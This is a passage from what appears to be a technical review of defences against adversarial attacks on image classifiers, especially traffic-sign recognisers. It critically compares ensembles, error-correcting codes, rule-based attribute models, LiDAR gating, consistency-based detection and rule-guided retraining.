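In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) studied why perturbations transfer between networks that share no weights. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and added a term to the loss that pushed the two sets of weights apart. The distance between the weights had no relation to how often attacks transferred.

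A linear formula could predict the features in a late layer of one network from those of the other almost exactly, for both ordinary and perturbed pictures. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the two sets of features, then Z₂ ≈ Z₁W for some matrix W, leaving out a constant. A score Z₂v that the second network computes from its features is therefore approximately Z₁(Wv), which is also a linear function of the first network's features. In this respect, the two networks behave like two heads on one backbone, and an attack that changes the features of one will change those of the other in a corresponding way.

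Wiedeman and Wang then penalised this linear relationship during training. Transfer fell substantially at every attack size they tested, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 97% to about 95%. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation that similar features help perturbations transfer. The result has limited bearing on defence, however, because they used single-step attacks on one network at a time, and an attacker who targets both networks doesn't need the perturbation to transfer.

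Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*, tried to make attacks on all members harder. For each member i, they added this penalty to the training loss:

cos(g_i, ḡ) · Σ_{j≠i} cos(g_j, ḡ)

Here g_i is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the pixels, ḡ is the average of all the members' gradients, and the cosine measures how closely two gradients align. If the other members' gradients mostly align with the average, training pushes member i's gradient away from it. A second term is meant to balance the sizes of the gradients. Luo and colleagues report less transfer and greater robustness than earlier ensemble defences.

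Different gradient directions give an ensemble only limited protection against attack. Suppose three networks decide by majority vote, have gradients of equal size, and are equally close to making an error. An attacker needs to fool only two of them, so the best small change points midway between those two networks' gradients. If the angle between these gradients is θ, each network's loss rises cos(θ/2) times as fast as it would under an attack on that network alone.

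The defender does best when the three gradients are 120 degrees apart, because at least two of any three gradients must be within 120 degrees of each other. At 120 degrees, the factor is cos 60° = 0.5, so the attacker needs a change twice as large. This calculation applies to small perturbations with a limit on their combined size. The changes that fool undefended networks are usually imperceptible, so they will often remain imperceptible when doubled.

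### Giving each member a different question

Error-correcting output codes make the members differ by design. Instead of asking every network to name the class, the designer gives each one a different yes-or-no question about which group the class belongs to. The pattern of answers then identifies the class. Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with three classes and four networks. Here is their example, with traffic signs as the classes:

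| | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yield | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Network A separates speed-limit signs from the other two, and network B separates yield signs from the rest. If the four networks output 1010, the system classifies the sign as "stop". If they output a pattern that isn't in the table, the system chooses the row that differs from it in the fewest places.

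Suppose network C errs on a stop sign and the output is 1000. This differs from the stop row in one place and from each of the others in two, so the system still answers "stop". But D's task is the reverse of C's, since C detects whether the sign is a stop sign and D detects whether it isn't. Song and colleagues point out that an attack that fools one will also fool the other. The output is then 1001, which differs from the stop row in two places and from each of the other rows in only one, so the code can't correct the errors as it could when only C was wrong.

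A good code therefore needs rows that are far apart and columns that divide the classes differently. If every two rows differ in at least d places, the system can correct any ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. Philippon and Gagné used 16 networks and rows at least 8 places apart, so their system can correct any three errors and an attacker must fool at least four networks.

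Early results for this defence were misleading. Philippon and Gagné recount that Verma and Swami (2019) reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues (2020) reduced it to less than 5% within the same limit on pixel changes. Tramèr's team computed perturbations directly from the members' raw outputs, bypassing later operations that had made the gradients unreliable.

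Verma and Swami had also saved computation by sharing most layers within groups of four members. Philippon and Gagné compared this arrangement with groups of two and with fully separate networks. They attacked the whole ensemble and kept the last successful perturbation from each PGD search.

| 16-member code on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Four members share each feature extractor | 88.5% | 1.4% |
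| Two members share each feature extractor | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| Every member has its own | 85.8% | 26.4% |

The members had the same questions and training pictures in all three rows, so this is unusually direct evidence that shared layers increase joint failure. The number of wrong members also supports this. With groups of four, successful perturbations most often made eight members wrong, which is the minimum distance between two rows. With separate networks, the counts varied more, and many were close to the threshold of four. However, separate networks also give the ensemble many more weights in total, which could also explain the difference.

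The fully separate code kept 26.4% accuracy under attack, while an ordinary ensemble of 16 fell to almost zero. This comparison is harder to interpret because the coded members were trained on yes-or-no questions, for longer and with a different loss function. In the face experiments, changing the loss function alone made separate networks' predictions much easier to flip. Codes with 32 and 64 separate members could correct more errors but did slightly worse against the strongest attacks, which Philippon and Gagné attribute to the members' questions being less different from one another.

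Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about shared layers. Their 30-member code was 71.6% accurate under PGD attack when its members shared most of their layers, and 51.1% accurate when they shared none. The version without sharing was also less accurate on ordinary images, at 79.2% compared with 85.1%. They suggest that it had too many weights and overfitted.

There are two reasons to doubt the 71.6%. Under the same attack, with a limit of 0.04, Song and colleagues measured 63.1% accuracy for Verma and Swami's defence, whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced to less than 5% with a smaller limit. In another of Song and colleagues' experiments, their own network scored only 59.6% with a limit of 0.03. A larger limit permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a thorough search should never give a higher accuracy with the larger limit. The attack probably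 missed many successful perturbations, and Philippon and Gagné's result is more credible.

Song and colleagues also added a training term intended to make the members more diverse. Removing it from a ten-member version reduced accuracy under attack from 41.2% to 17.0%. But the final form of the term rewards each member for being less confident in its own answer and does not compare members with each other. The gain may therefore come from gradients that are smoother or less useful to an attacker, instead of from greater diversity.

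Their code did help when the attacker had computed the perturbations on a different network. On 392 perturbed German traffic signs, an ordinary ResNet-20 had 48.2% accuracy and the coded ensemble had 79.6%. Strauss and colleagues' ensembles also did better than single networks when the attack used only one member's gradient. Diversity plausibly gives some protection against an attacker who can't examine all the members.

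Training on perturbed pictures improved Philippon and Gagné's separate networks further. When each network trained on perturbations computed against it alone, accuracy under attack rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 80.7%. With perturbations computed against the whole ensemble, accuracy under attack reached only 34.2%, at almost the same ordinary accuracy. Philippon and Gagné think the gain was smaller because a perturbation can defeat the ensemble by fooling only some of its members, so the others train on pictures that aren't especially hard for them.

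## Checking a stop sign by its shape and colour: attribute models joined by rules

Traffic regulations fix which shapes, colours and words go together, so a system can use one attribute of a sign to check another. If one model classifies a sign as a stop sign and another classifies its outline as circular, at least one of them is wrong. The check is less reliable when the models tend to fail together. If a perturbation causes one model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign and the other to classify its octagonal outline as a circle, the two wrong answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

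### Rules in both directions

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) built KEMLP, a system of this kind for road signs. Its main model is a convolutional network that names the sign from the whole picture. Another 17 auxiliary models each answer a yes-or-no question, and one more reads the digits on speed-limit signs. The system covers only 12 of the 43 kinds of sign in a German dataset, because each kind needs its own rules and detectors.

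Each kind of sign has two rules. A *preventative* rule states what the sign must have, for example that a stop sign must be an octagon. A *permissive* rule states what is enough to identify the sign, for example that an octagon must be a stop sign. The border alone is enough to identify six of the twelve signs, including stop and yield. The other six share their borders with other signs, so their permissive rules use the contents, such as an arrow or the digits 50.

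To check a border, KEMLP first separates the sign from the background with GrabCut, an older algorithm without a neural network. It then erases everything except the border, and a small network performs a single classification on what is left. To check the contents, it erases the border instead and traces the edges of the symbols.

Each border model in KEMLP uses both shape and colour, so there is no separate check for either. KEMLP has two models for the octagon, one for the permissive rule and one for the preventative rule. They share a design and receive the same border pixels, but training mostly penalised false octagons for the permissive model and missed octagons for the preventative one. A perturbation that spoils the border could easily mislead both models.

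The rules are not absolute. Each model has a weight, and for the question "is this a stop sign?" KEMLP adds up the weighted answers:

score = b ± w_main + (weights of permissive models that answer yes) − (weights of preventative models that answer no)

The main model's weight is added to the score if the model reports a stop sign and subtracted if it doesn't, and b is a constant that reflects how common stop signs are. The probability of a stop sign is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so the combined answer is yes when the score is positive. A permissive model that answers no contributes nothing, because the rule "octagons are stop signs" doesn't apply to other shapes. A preventative model that answers yes also contributes nothing.

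### One sign through the rules

Suppose a simplified system has one shape model and, unlike KEMLP, a separate colour model. Let b be zero and the illustrative weights be 2 for the main model, 3 for "an octagon must be a stop sign", 1.5 for "a stop sign must be an octagon" and 0.8 for "a stop sign must be red". Red has no permissive rule because many other signs are red. The picture shows a real stop sign.

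| Which models are wrong | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 = 5 | Stop |
| Main | −2 + 3 = 1 | Stop |
| Main and colour | −2 + 3 − 0.8 = 0.2 | Stop |
| Shape | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | Stop |
| Shape and colour | 2 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | Not stop |
| Main and shape | −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 | Not stop |

The design is meant for the case in the second row, where an attack fools the main model and the octagon rule corrects it. The system also gives the right answer when the main model is right and only one auxiliary model is wrong. But when the shape and colour models are both wrong, they overrule a correct main model, causing an error that the main model alone would not have made.

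How often that happens depends on how correlated the two models' errors are. The correlation would rise if the shape model had learned to use redness as evidence of an octagon.

### What the theorems assume

Gürel and colleagues' theorems assume that, for a given true label, the models err independently of one another. The assumption applies separately to ordinary and attacked pictures, so it allows the octagon model to be less accurate under attack. But it rules out any tendency for the models to err on the same attacked pictures, which one would expect if some pictures are murkier than others or some perturbations do more damage. The assumption is hard to reconcile with the two octagon models, which share an input and a design, and with Yu and colleagues' finding that plain noise worsened all four heads of their fine-tuned sign networks.

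One result shows how much depends on independence. Suppose the main model is always right on ordinary pictures and always wrong on attacked ones, and n permissive and n preventative models support it. Each casts its vote when it should with probability α and when it shouldn't with probability ε. Then, if both classes are equally common,

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, five models of each kind guarantee 97.3% accuracy, and ten of each guarantee 99.9%. But if models of the same kind always agreed with each other, a system that broke ties at random would be right 80% of the time, however many models it had.

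A second theorem gives a sufficient condition for KEMLP to beat the main model alone. With one model of each kind, as in the stop sign system, even perfect auxiliary models can't meet this condition unless the main model is right less than a quarter of the time, averaged over ordinary and attacked pictures. The theorem therefore guarantees little about the system that Gürel and colleagues tested, though that system may still beat the main model when the condition isn't met.

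### Results by attack

The table shows accuracy for the ordinary main network and for KEMLP built around it. Pixel limits are on a scale of 0 to 255. "Computed" patterns, such as fog and snow, are ones that an attacker optimises to fool the network, and each is shown at the stronger of two settings. The last three rows show ordinary image damage.

| Accuracy (%) | Main model alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
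| No attack | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 |
| Pixel changes up to 4 | 67.3 | 85.4 |
| Pixel changes up to 8 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| Pixel changes up to 16 | 13.5 | 48.9 |
| Pixel changes up to 32 | 3.6 | 26.1 |
| Computed fog | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Computed snow | 24.5 | 53.2 |
| Computed JPEG artefacts | 27.0 | 63.4 |
| Computed elastic distortion | 24.3 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary fog | 76.2 | 78.1 |
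| Altered contrast | 57.6 | 72.4 |
| Altered brightness | 85.5 | 89.6 |

The gains are large almost everywhere, with ordinary fog the main exception. The sticker result is the most striking, but it comes from the smallest test, which used 40 pictures of stop signs with digitally added stickers designed in an earlier study. KEMLP recognised 35 of the signs, while the main model recognised 2.

The main model failed almost completely with both the stickers and the largest pixel changes, yet KEMLP scored 87.5% with the stickers and 26.1% with the pixel changes. The auxiliary models must account for much of the difference. They evidently worked on the signs with stickers but failed on many of the heavily perturbed pictures, although the attacker had computed the perturbation against the main model only. The perturbation may have transferred to the border models, or it may simply have damaged the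 border. Some of the gap could also be due to the sticker test containing only stop signs, whose border is unique.

None of these attacks targeted the main and auxiliary models together. GrabCut and the edge detector provide no gradients, so Gürel and colleagues could not run PGD on the whole system in the usual way. They trained an ordinary network to imitate KEMLP's answers and attacked that network instead. With pixel changes up to 8, KEMLP kept 76.2% accuracy, more than under the attack on its main model, though the weights differed between the two tests. They cite such results as evidence that the gains don't come just from hidden gradients. That is reasonable, but an imitation with no separate border check is a poor guide to the perturbations that would fool a border check. An attacker also doesn't need GrabCut's gradient to fool it. Tramèr and colleagues broke the error-correcting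 code described earlier by working around the steps that had made its gradients unreliable.

The choice of weights also favours KEMLP. The main model is nearly perfect on ordinary pictures, so training on those alone would have given it almost all the influence. Gürel and colleagues therefore scrambled its answer in a share of the training examples, which simulates an attack on the main model that leaves the auxiliary models untouched. They tried eleven values of this share and reported results for the best one, which was 80% for the pixel attacks, 40% for the stickers and 20% for ordinary damage. A car has to use one set of weights without knowing which kind of attack or damage it will face. They report that KEMLP also beat the main models consistently with the share fixed at 50%, so the advantage doesn't depend entirely on this choice.

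Rules can also help a main model that lost accuracy when it was trained to be robust. A network adversarially trained with pixel changes up to 32 classified only 74.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, and KEMLP raised this to 91.5%. With changes up to 16, the combination scored 72.0%, the best result at that limit.

### Shape from a laser, colour from a formula

A perturbation of the camera picture can't transfer to a model that doesn't use the camera. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) obtained a sign's shape from LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. In their example, the image classifier labels an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the laser points still form an octagon.

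In their system, a first classifier determines the sign's shape, and a second one, specific to that shape, chooses among the signs that have it. An attacker who can alter only the camera picture can't make the system classify a stop sign as a circular sign, because no circular sign is among the options. A US stop sign is practically the only octagonal sign, so its shape is almost enough to identify it.

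Having fewer options also helps the second classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure robustness with randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the top answer and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up, then no perturbation with a combined size below

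R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With p_A = 0.80 and p_B = 0.15, the bracket is 1.88. If the shape rules out the runner-up and the next candidate has p_B = 0.05, the bracket becomes 2.49 and the guaranteed radius grows by a third.

The LiDAR classifier acts as a gate, so the second classifier can't correct its errors, because the right sign is no longer among the options. In KEMLP, the other models may still correct an error by the octagon model. If the LiDAR classifier is right 98% of the time and the second 97%, the system is right on about 95% of signs, less often than either classifier alone. The design also needs an expensive second sensor, and the two sensors aren't fully independent. Snow on the sign or a branch in front of it affects both, and someone can fool both by screwing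 a round board over the sign. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider only perturbations of limited mathematical size and exclude larger physical changes.

For colour, an engineer can replace the learned network with a fixed rule. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. When red is the strongest of a pixel's three values, the hue is

60° × (green − blue) / (largest value − smallest value)

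A well-lit red pixel with RGB values (180, 30, 40) has a hue of −4°. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8, the hue stays between about −10° and 3°, so a rule that accepts any hue within 20° of pure red can't be fooled at that pixel. Ordinary networks don't offer such a simple guarantee. The rule also involves no training, so it can't have learned to associate octagons with red, but that association could return if a learned model chooses which pixels belong to the sign.

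The guarantee fails in poor light. A dark pixel with values (60, 50, 52) also counts as red, with a hue of −12°, but changing each channel by 8 can turn it into (52, 58, 44), a yellowish green with a hue of 86°. A fixed rule can't learn to allow for faded paint or orange street lighting, and an infrared camera at night records no hue. The rule removes the learned link between colour and shape, but unlike LiDAR it still depends on the camera picture, so damage to the picture can still affect both.

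### Using disagreement as an alarm

A system can also leave contradictions unresolved and treat them as a sign of attack, such as when a goatee is reported on a face with no beard. If two models are wrong in unrelated ways, their outputs will usually still conflict. The attack goes unnoticed only if both models are wrong in ways that are consistent with each other. Detection therefore requires the models to fail differently, which is a weaker condition than failing on different pictures.

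Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with driving scenes. They compared an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object, with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object and labels it. Two findings match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two shares of matched findings, which simplifies to

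C = 2 × matches / (objects detected + objects segmented)

If each model finds 10 objects and 9 of them match, C is 0.90. If an attack makes the detector report 60 objects, of which 2 match the segmentation, C falls to 4/70, or 0.06. The system raises an alarm when C is below a chosen threshold.

They tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street scenes, attacking one model at a time with 40-step PGD that could change each pixel by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The AUC, which is the probability that a random attacked picture scores lower than a random clean one, was above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best.

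The best pairs had similar designs and the same type of backbone, although attacks transferred between them most easily. For example, an attack on a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced its accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18, and the same pictures reduced the score of a segmentation model with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. Both models failed on these pictures, but they detected different numbers and kinds of nonexistent objects. They would look closely linked when measured by ρ, which ignores how an output is wrong, but the alarm still worked almost perfectly. Similar models also agree more on clean pictures, which makes a drop in C easier to notice. These were separate networks with backbones of the same design, so the result doesn't establish that two heads on a single shared backbone would disagree as much.

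### Attackers who want the outputs to agree

An attacker who knows about the alarm will attack both models. Chen and colleagues tested this in two ways. The joint attack raises the sum of the two models' losses. The adaptive attack also rewards agreement, by raising

β × (similarity of the two models' proposed objects) + (1 − β) × (detection loss + segmentation loss)

Their table gives accuracy scores, out of 100, for a detector and a segmentation model with different backbones.

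| Attack | Detection accuracy | Segmentation accuracy | Consistency C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On detection | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On segmentation | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The joint attack ruined both outputs but still left them inconsistent with each other. The adaptive attack did slightly less damage and made the outputs more consistent, but their consistency was still not close to the clean score. Even with β at 0.995, the AUC was 0.95.

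This is encouraging, but the attack was probably far from the best possible one. It rewards general similarity between long lists of candidate objects, most of which the models discard before producing an output, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula could be improved. A more direct attack would choose one false scene in advance, say with a lorry where the stop sign is, and push both models towards it. The attack by He and colleagues was equivalent, as it made every relevant network in an ensemble report the same wrong digit. A sign checker built from attribute models is closer to the digit case than to the street scenes, because a false answer that breaks none of the rules can be short, such as white, rectangular and with the digits 50.

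An attacker may also not need to ruin the whole scene. Suppose again that each model finds 10 objects and 9 match, and that a perturbation removes a matched stop sign from both outputs and changes nothing else. C goes from 0.90 to 16/18, or 0.89. If the sign disappears from the detector's output only, C is 16/19, or 0.84. Both values are well within the range of ordinary pictures, so a score for the whole scene is poorly suited to protecting one sign. The selective attacks by Guo and colleagues, which ruined one task and left the rest intact, suggest that an attack this precise is feasible.

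Chen and colleagues tested an emptier scene, where one object matters more. They printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to fool the detector and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres the detector missed the sign, but the segmentation model still found it, and the system logged an alarm. The pattern targeted only the detector, so the test doesn't cover a sign designed to fool both models.

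### Contradictions without an attacker

Checks like these can also raise false alarms on clean pictures. Lima, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition*, trained separate networks to recognise a vehicle's colour, make, model and type, such as car or truck. Their 24,945 pictures came from police surveillance cameras in Brazil. The best design was right about colour on 93.5% of test pictures, make on 94.4%, model on 90.9% and type on 96.1%. It was right about all four on 80.2% of pictures.

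If the errors were independent, all four answers would be right on 0.935 × 0.944 × 0.909 × 0.961, or 77.1%, of pictures. The observed figure was 80.2%, so the errors overlap somewhat, but unevenly. Type and make were both right on 91.5% of pictures and both wrong on about 1.0%, compared with 0.2% under independence, which gives a ρ of roughly 0.18. The three answers other than colour were all right on 85.5% of pictures. Multiplying this by colour's 93.5% accuracy gives 79.9%, close to the observed 80.2%. Colour errors were therefore nearly independent of the rest, as a checker's errors need to be.

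Errors in type and make overlap partly because some pictures are hard for both tasks. Infrared night pictures made up 21.5% of the dataset but accounted for 53.4% of the make errors and 39.4% of the type errors. If the test pictures had the same share of infrared, and errors were independent within the night pictures and within the rest, both answers would be wrong on about 0.3% of pictures. That leaves most of the 1.0% unexplained. The rest could come from other kinds of bad picture, or from vehicles that resemble another manufacturer's in several ways.

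On 2.9% of pictures, the networks identified the model correctly but gave the wrong make, for example by recognising a Ducato but not labelling it a Fiat. Lima and colleagues attribute this to the networks' use of different features. Maps of the pixels that influenced the answers showed that the make network relied mainly on the manufacturer's badge and the model network on parts such as the headlights. If the badge is blurred, only the make network fails. That separation is desirable for an attack detector, although it also causes the contradictions between make and model.

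They are also useful, because they expose about half of all the errors in make, and a rule that derived the make from the model would correct those errors. But using them to detect attacks would be a nuisance, because it would raise at least 290 false alarms in every 10,000 clean pictures, and more if the system also flagged pictures with the right make and a model from another manufacturer.

Models whose errors are more independent raise more false alarms. In the earlier example of two voters with 10% error rates, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.5 halved their disagreements. A pair of sign models with correlated errors would likewise raise fewer false alarms, but it would make many more joint errors, some of them consistent enough to pass unnoticed.

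## Stop signs that are blue: testing and retraining against unintended dependence

Every stop sign in Germany is red, has eight sides and carries the word STOP. Because these cues always appear together, a shape classifier that relies on the color or the word makes no extra errors on such signs, and neither training nor testing on them can separate the cues. Testing on pictures of signs that don't exist, such as blue octagons, can expose the dependence, but removing it usually requires changing the training.

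In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) generated impossible signs to find out which attributes a network's features contain, then retrained the network using rules such as "a red octagon is a stop sign". They used the rules only in training, so the finished classifier runs without them, whereas KEMLP applies similar rules to the outputs of several models whenever it classifies a sign.

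### Signs that no road has

The real pictures came from GTSRB, a collection of German road-sign photographs in 43 classes. Stop signs are the only octagonal signs in the collection and the only ones with the word STOP, so a classifier's score on these pictures can't show whether it detects the shape or the word.

Dankworth and colleagues therefore generated 7,227 small images that freely combine five shapes, five colour schemes and the symbols of ordinary signs on random backgrounds. They include a blue diamond with the word STOP and a yellow triangle with a speed limit of 100. If all pairs of shape and colour are equally common, only one octagon in five is red, so a classifier that detected octagons by their red colour would miss the rest.

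### Finding the octagon inside the network

The sign classifiers output only the name of the sign. To find out whether a network's features also indicate an octagon, Dankworth and colleagues attached linear probes to its hidden layers. Like the decoders in the Trifeature experiments, the probes are single linear layers trained on the activations of a frozen network. Each probe scores one attribute between 0 and 1.

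They scored the probes by F1. For the "octagon" probe, this is the harmonic mean of the share of its "octagon" answers that are right and the share of octagons it finds. In all five kinds of network they tested, the probes for "octagon" and "red" scored at least 0.97. The probe for the word STOP was much less reliable. In networks trained on ordinary signs, it scored from 0.20 in a vision transformer to 0.90 in a VGG-16.

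Networks trained on real signs therefore kept outline and colour in separable form, although the training labels never required it. This is more encouraging than the Trifeature experiments, where training made shape harder to decode from some layers. But shape was decodable in those experiments even with random weights, and Dankworth and colleagues don't report probe scores for untrained networks, so the separability may not come from training.

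Dankworth and colleagues included some real signs in the probes' training data to help the probes work on photographs, but this restored part of the real-world link between octagons and the word STOP. Probes, like any other classifier, can come to depend on accompanying cues. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) addresses this problem.

A more direct test would run the sign classifier itself on a blue stop sign and record its prediction. Dankworth and colleagues report no such result. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describes a comparable test of classifiers built from image generators, using synthetic pictures of objects with unnatural colours, shapes or materials. The classifiers defaulted to each object's usual attribute.

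### Attacking a rule instead of a label

An ordinary attack on a stop sign is designed only to lower the network's score for "stop sign". Dankworth and colleagues' attack targets a rule that connects the label to the probes, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". It succeeds if the probes still detect red and an octagon but the network no longer labels the picture a stop sign.

PGD needs a quantity that changes gradually with the pixels, and a rule that is simply true or false provides no useful gradient. Fuzzy logic solves this by allowing truth values anywhere between 0 and 1. In the version used here, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, "A or B" takes the larger, and "not A" is 1 − A. If we read "A implies B" as "not A, or B", the rule has the value

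max( 1 − min(red, octagon), stop )

The table shows this for three versions of one picture, with illustrative scores.

| | Red | Octagon | Stop sign | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Only the label is wrong | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Label and octagon are both wrong | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A label attack succeeds in both altered versions. The rule attack succeeds only when the octagon score stays high, so it searches for pictures where the network gets the label wrong but still detects the octagon, rather than pictures where both outputs fail. Retraining on such a picture with its correct label rewards the network for using shape and colour when another cue has caused an error.

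Attacking a rule can also expose errors that attacking the label would miss. An attack on "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" can produce a picture that the network still labels a stop sign even though the probe no longer detects an octagon. Because the label is still correct, this result would count as a failed attack if the goal were only to change the label.

In practice, attacks on the rule and attacks on the label overlap heavily. The gradient of a maximum follows only the larger term, which on the original picture is the stop-sign score, so the first step against the rule is the same as a step against the label. The octagon score affects the search only once the stop-sign score drops below 1 − octagon, which is 0.10 if the octagon score stays at 0.90. In the ResNet-8, the VGG-16 and the vision transformer, at least 99% of the pictures from rule attacks on ordinary signs also had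 the wrong label.

The rules in the experiment were stricter than this example. A stop sign had to be red, octagonal and marked STOP, and any sign with all three attributes had to be a stop sign. Because the probe for the word was unreliable, an attack could sometimes break the rule by lowering an already low score, without affecting the label or the shape. One of the eight rules is also wrong as printed, because it makes every white circle with a red border a no-entry sign, which contradicts the rules for speed limits.

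### Retraining away a planted shortcut

Dankworth and colleagues added a coloured rectangle to the left side of each sign to create a dependence whose cause they knew. The rectangle was always in the same position, and its colour was unique to the sign's class. It covered 5 × 5 pixels of a 64 × 64 picture, or 0.6% of the area, but four of the five kinds of network still came to rely on it.

They then retrained each network on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. The table gives F1 for naming the original signs, with the standard deviation over five runs. The last column shows a control in which the attack made the pictures fit the rules better instead of worse.

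| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary PGD | Rule attack | Reversed rule attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 ± 0.053 | 0.965 ± 0.007 | 0.965 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.004 |
| M3 | 0.989 ± 0.002 | 0.989 ± 0.001 | 0.989 ± 0.004 | 0.989 ± 0.002 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 ± 0.035 | 0.861 ± 0.050 | 0.881 ± 0.041 | 0.862 ± 0.050 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 ± 0.025 | 0.926 ± 0.008 | 0.939 ± 0.007 | 0.925 ± 0.011 |
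| VGG-16 | 0.689 ± 0.002 | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 0.993 ± 0.002 | 0.991 ± 0.003 |

Ordinary retraining produced nearly all the improvement. It raised the ResNet-8's score by 0.565 and the transformer's by 0.794, and using the rules added only 0.020 and 0.013. For the ResNet-8, the standard error of the difference between the two methods is √(0.050² + 0.041²)/√5, or about 0.029, so a gap of 0.020 could easily be due to chance.

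Of the five comparisons, only the transformer's suggests a real benefit, with a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. But for the transformer, rule-based retraining also scored 0.007 higher on signs that never had rectangles, so perhaps half of the small gain is unrelated to removing the shortcut.

The reversed attack worked about as well as ordinary PGD, so its exact aim seems to have mattered little. Its size may have mattered more. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 of its full range, or 76 on the 0-to-255 scale, a limit Dankworth and colleagues had chosen using handwritten digits. Among 43 colours, at least two must differ by no more than a third of the range in all three colour channels, so the attack could nearly turn one class's rectangle into another's. Training on such pictures would make the rectangle an unreliable cue.

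The clean pictures may also explain much of the recovery. Dankworth and colleagues don't specify whether the clean half of the retraining set still had the rectangles. If it didn't, that half alone could have taught the networks to read the signs. They report no control retrained only on clean pictures, which would settle this.

Ordinary retraining also gave better protection against PGD. On signs that never had rectangles, the transformer's F1 under attack was 0.866 after ordinary retraining and 0.689 after rule-based retraining. For M3 the scores were 0.935 and 0.788, while for the ResNet-8 and the VGG-16 they were nearly equal. This comparison favours ordinary retraining, which used the same kind of attack as the test. But rule-based retraining did no better even against its own kind of attack. On pictures altered to break the rules, the transformer satisfied 65% of the rules after ordinary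 retraining and 56% after rule-based retraining, and the other four networks scored about the same with either method.

### Satisfying a rule without using it

Dankworth and colleagues warn that a network can satisfy a rule without using it. For example, if the probe never detects the word STOP, the rule "red, octagonal and marked STOP implies stop sign" is always satisfied because its condition is never true.

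The VGG-16 trained with rectangles came close to this. After ordinary retraining, the F1 of its probe for the word STOP fell from 0.98 to 0.05, yet the share of rules the network satisfied on ordinary signs rose from 91% to 96%. The probes stayed fixed during retraining, so the network may still have represented the word in a form that the old probe couldn't detect. Either way, the higher compliance doesn't show that the network had begun to use the word.

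The ResNet-8 is an even clearer example. Before retraining, it satisfied 93% of the rules, but its F1 for naming signs was only 0.296. Its answers depended on the rectangle, even though its features encoded the outline almost perfectly (the octagon probe scored 0.999).

### When one task's label predicts another's

A multi-task network can develop a dependence because its tasks' labels are correlated. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats the cause of such a correlation as a confounder, an outside factor that links two labels and may differ between settings. For stop signs, the confounder is the traffic regulation that makes octagonal signs red.

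Suppose each picture has an outline cue that depends only on its shape label and a colour cue that depends only on its colour label. Each label is "yes" half the time, and the two labels agree with probability m. Hu and colleagues show that the statistically best shape classifier ignores colour only if m = 0.5.

With m = 0.95, colour alone gives odds of 19 to 1 against a clearly non-red sign being an octagon. If the sign's outline is slightly blurred and favours an octagon by 10 to 1, the combined odds are still 19 to 10 against, and the best classifier gets a blue octagon wrong. If a sharper outline favours an octagon by 100 to 1, the classifier gets it right. Testing only sharp pictures could therefore miss the dependence on colour.

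The proof applies to any classifier that receives both cues, including a separate shape network. Hu and colleagues argue that multi-task networks are at greater risk because the colour task requires the shared backbone to retain colour. Their evidence comes from pictures of two handwritten digits side by side, with one task for each digit. The test pictures paired digits that never appeared together in training.

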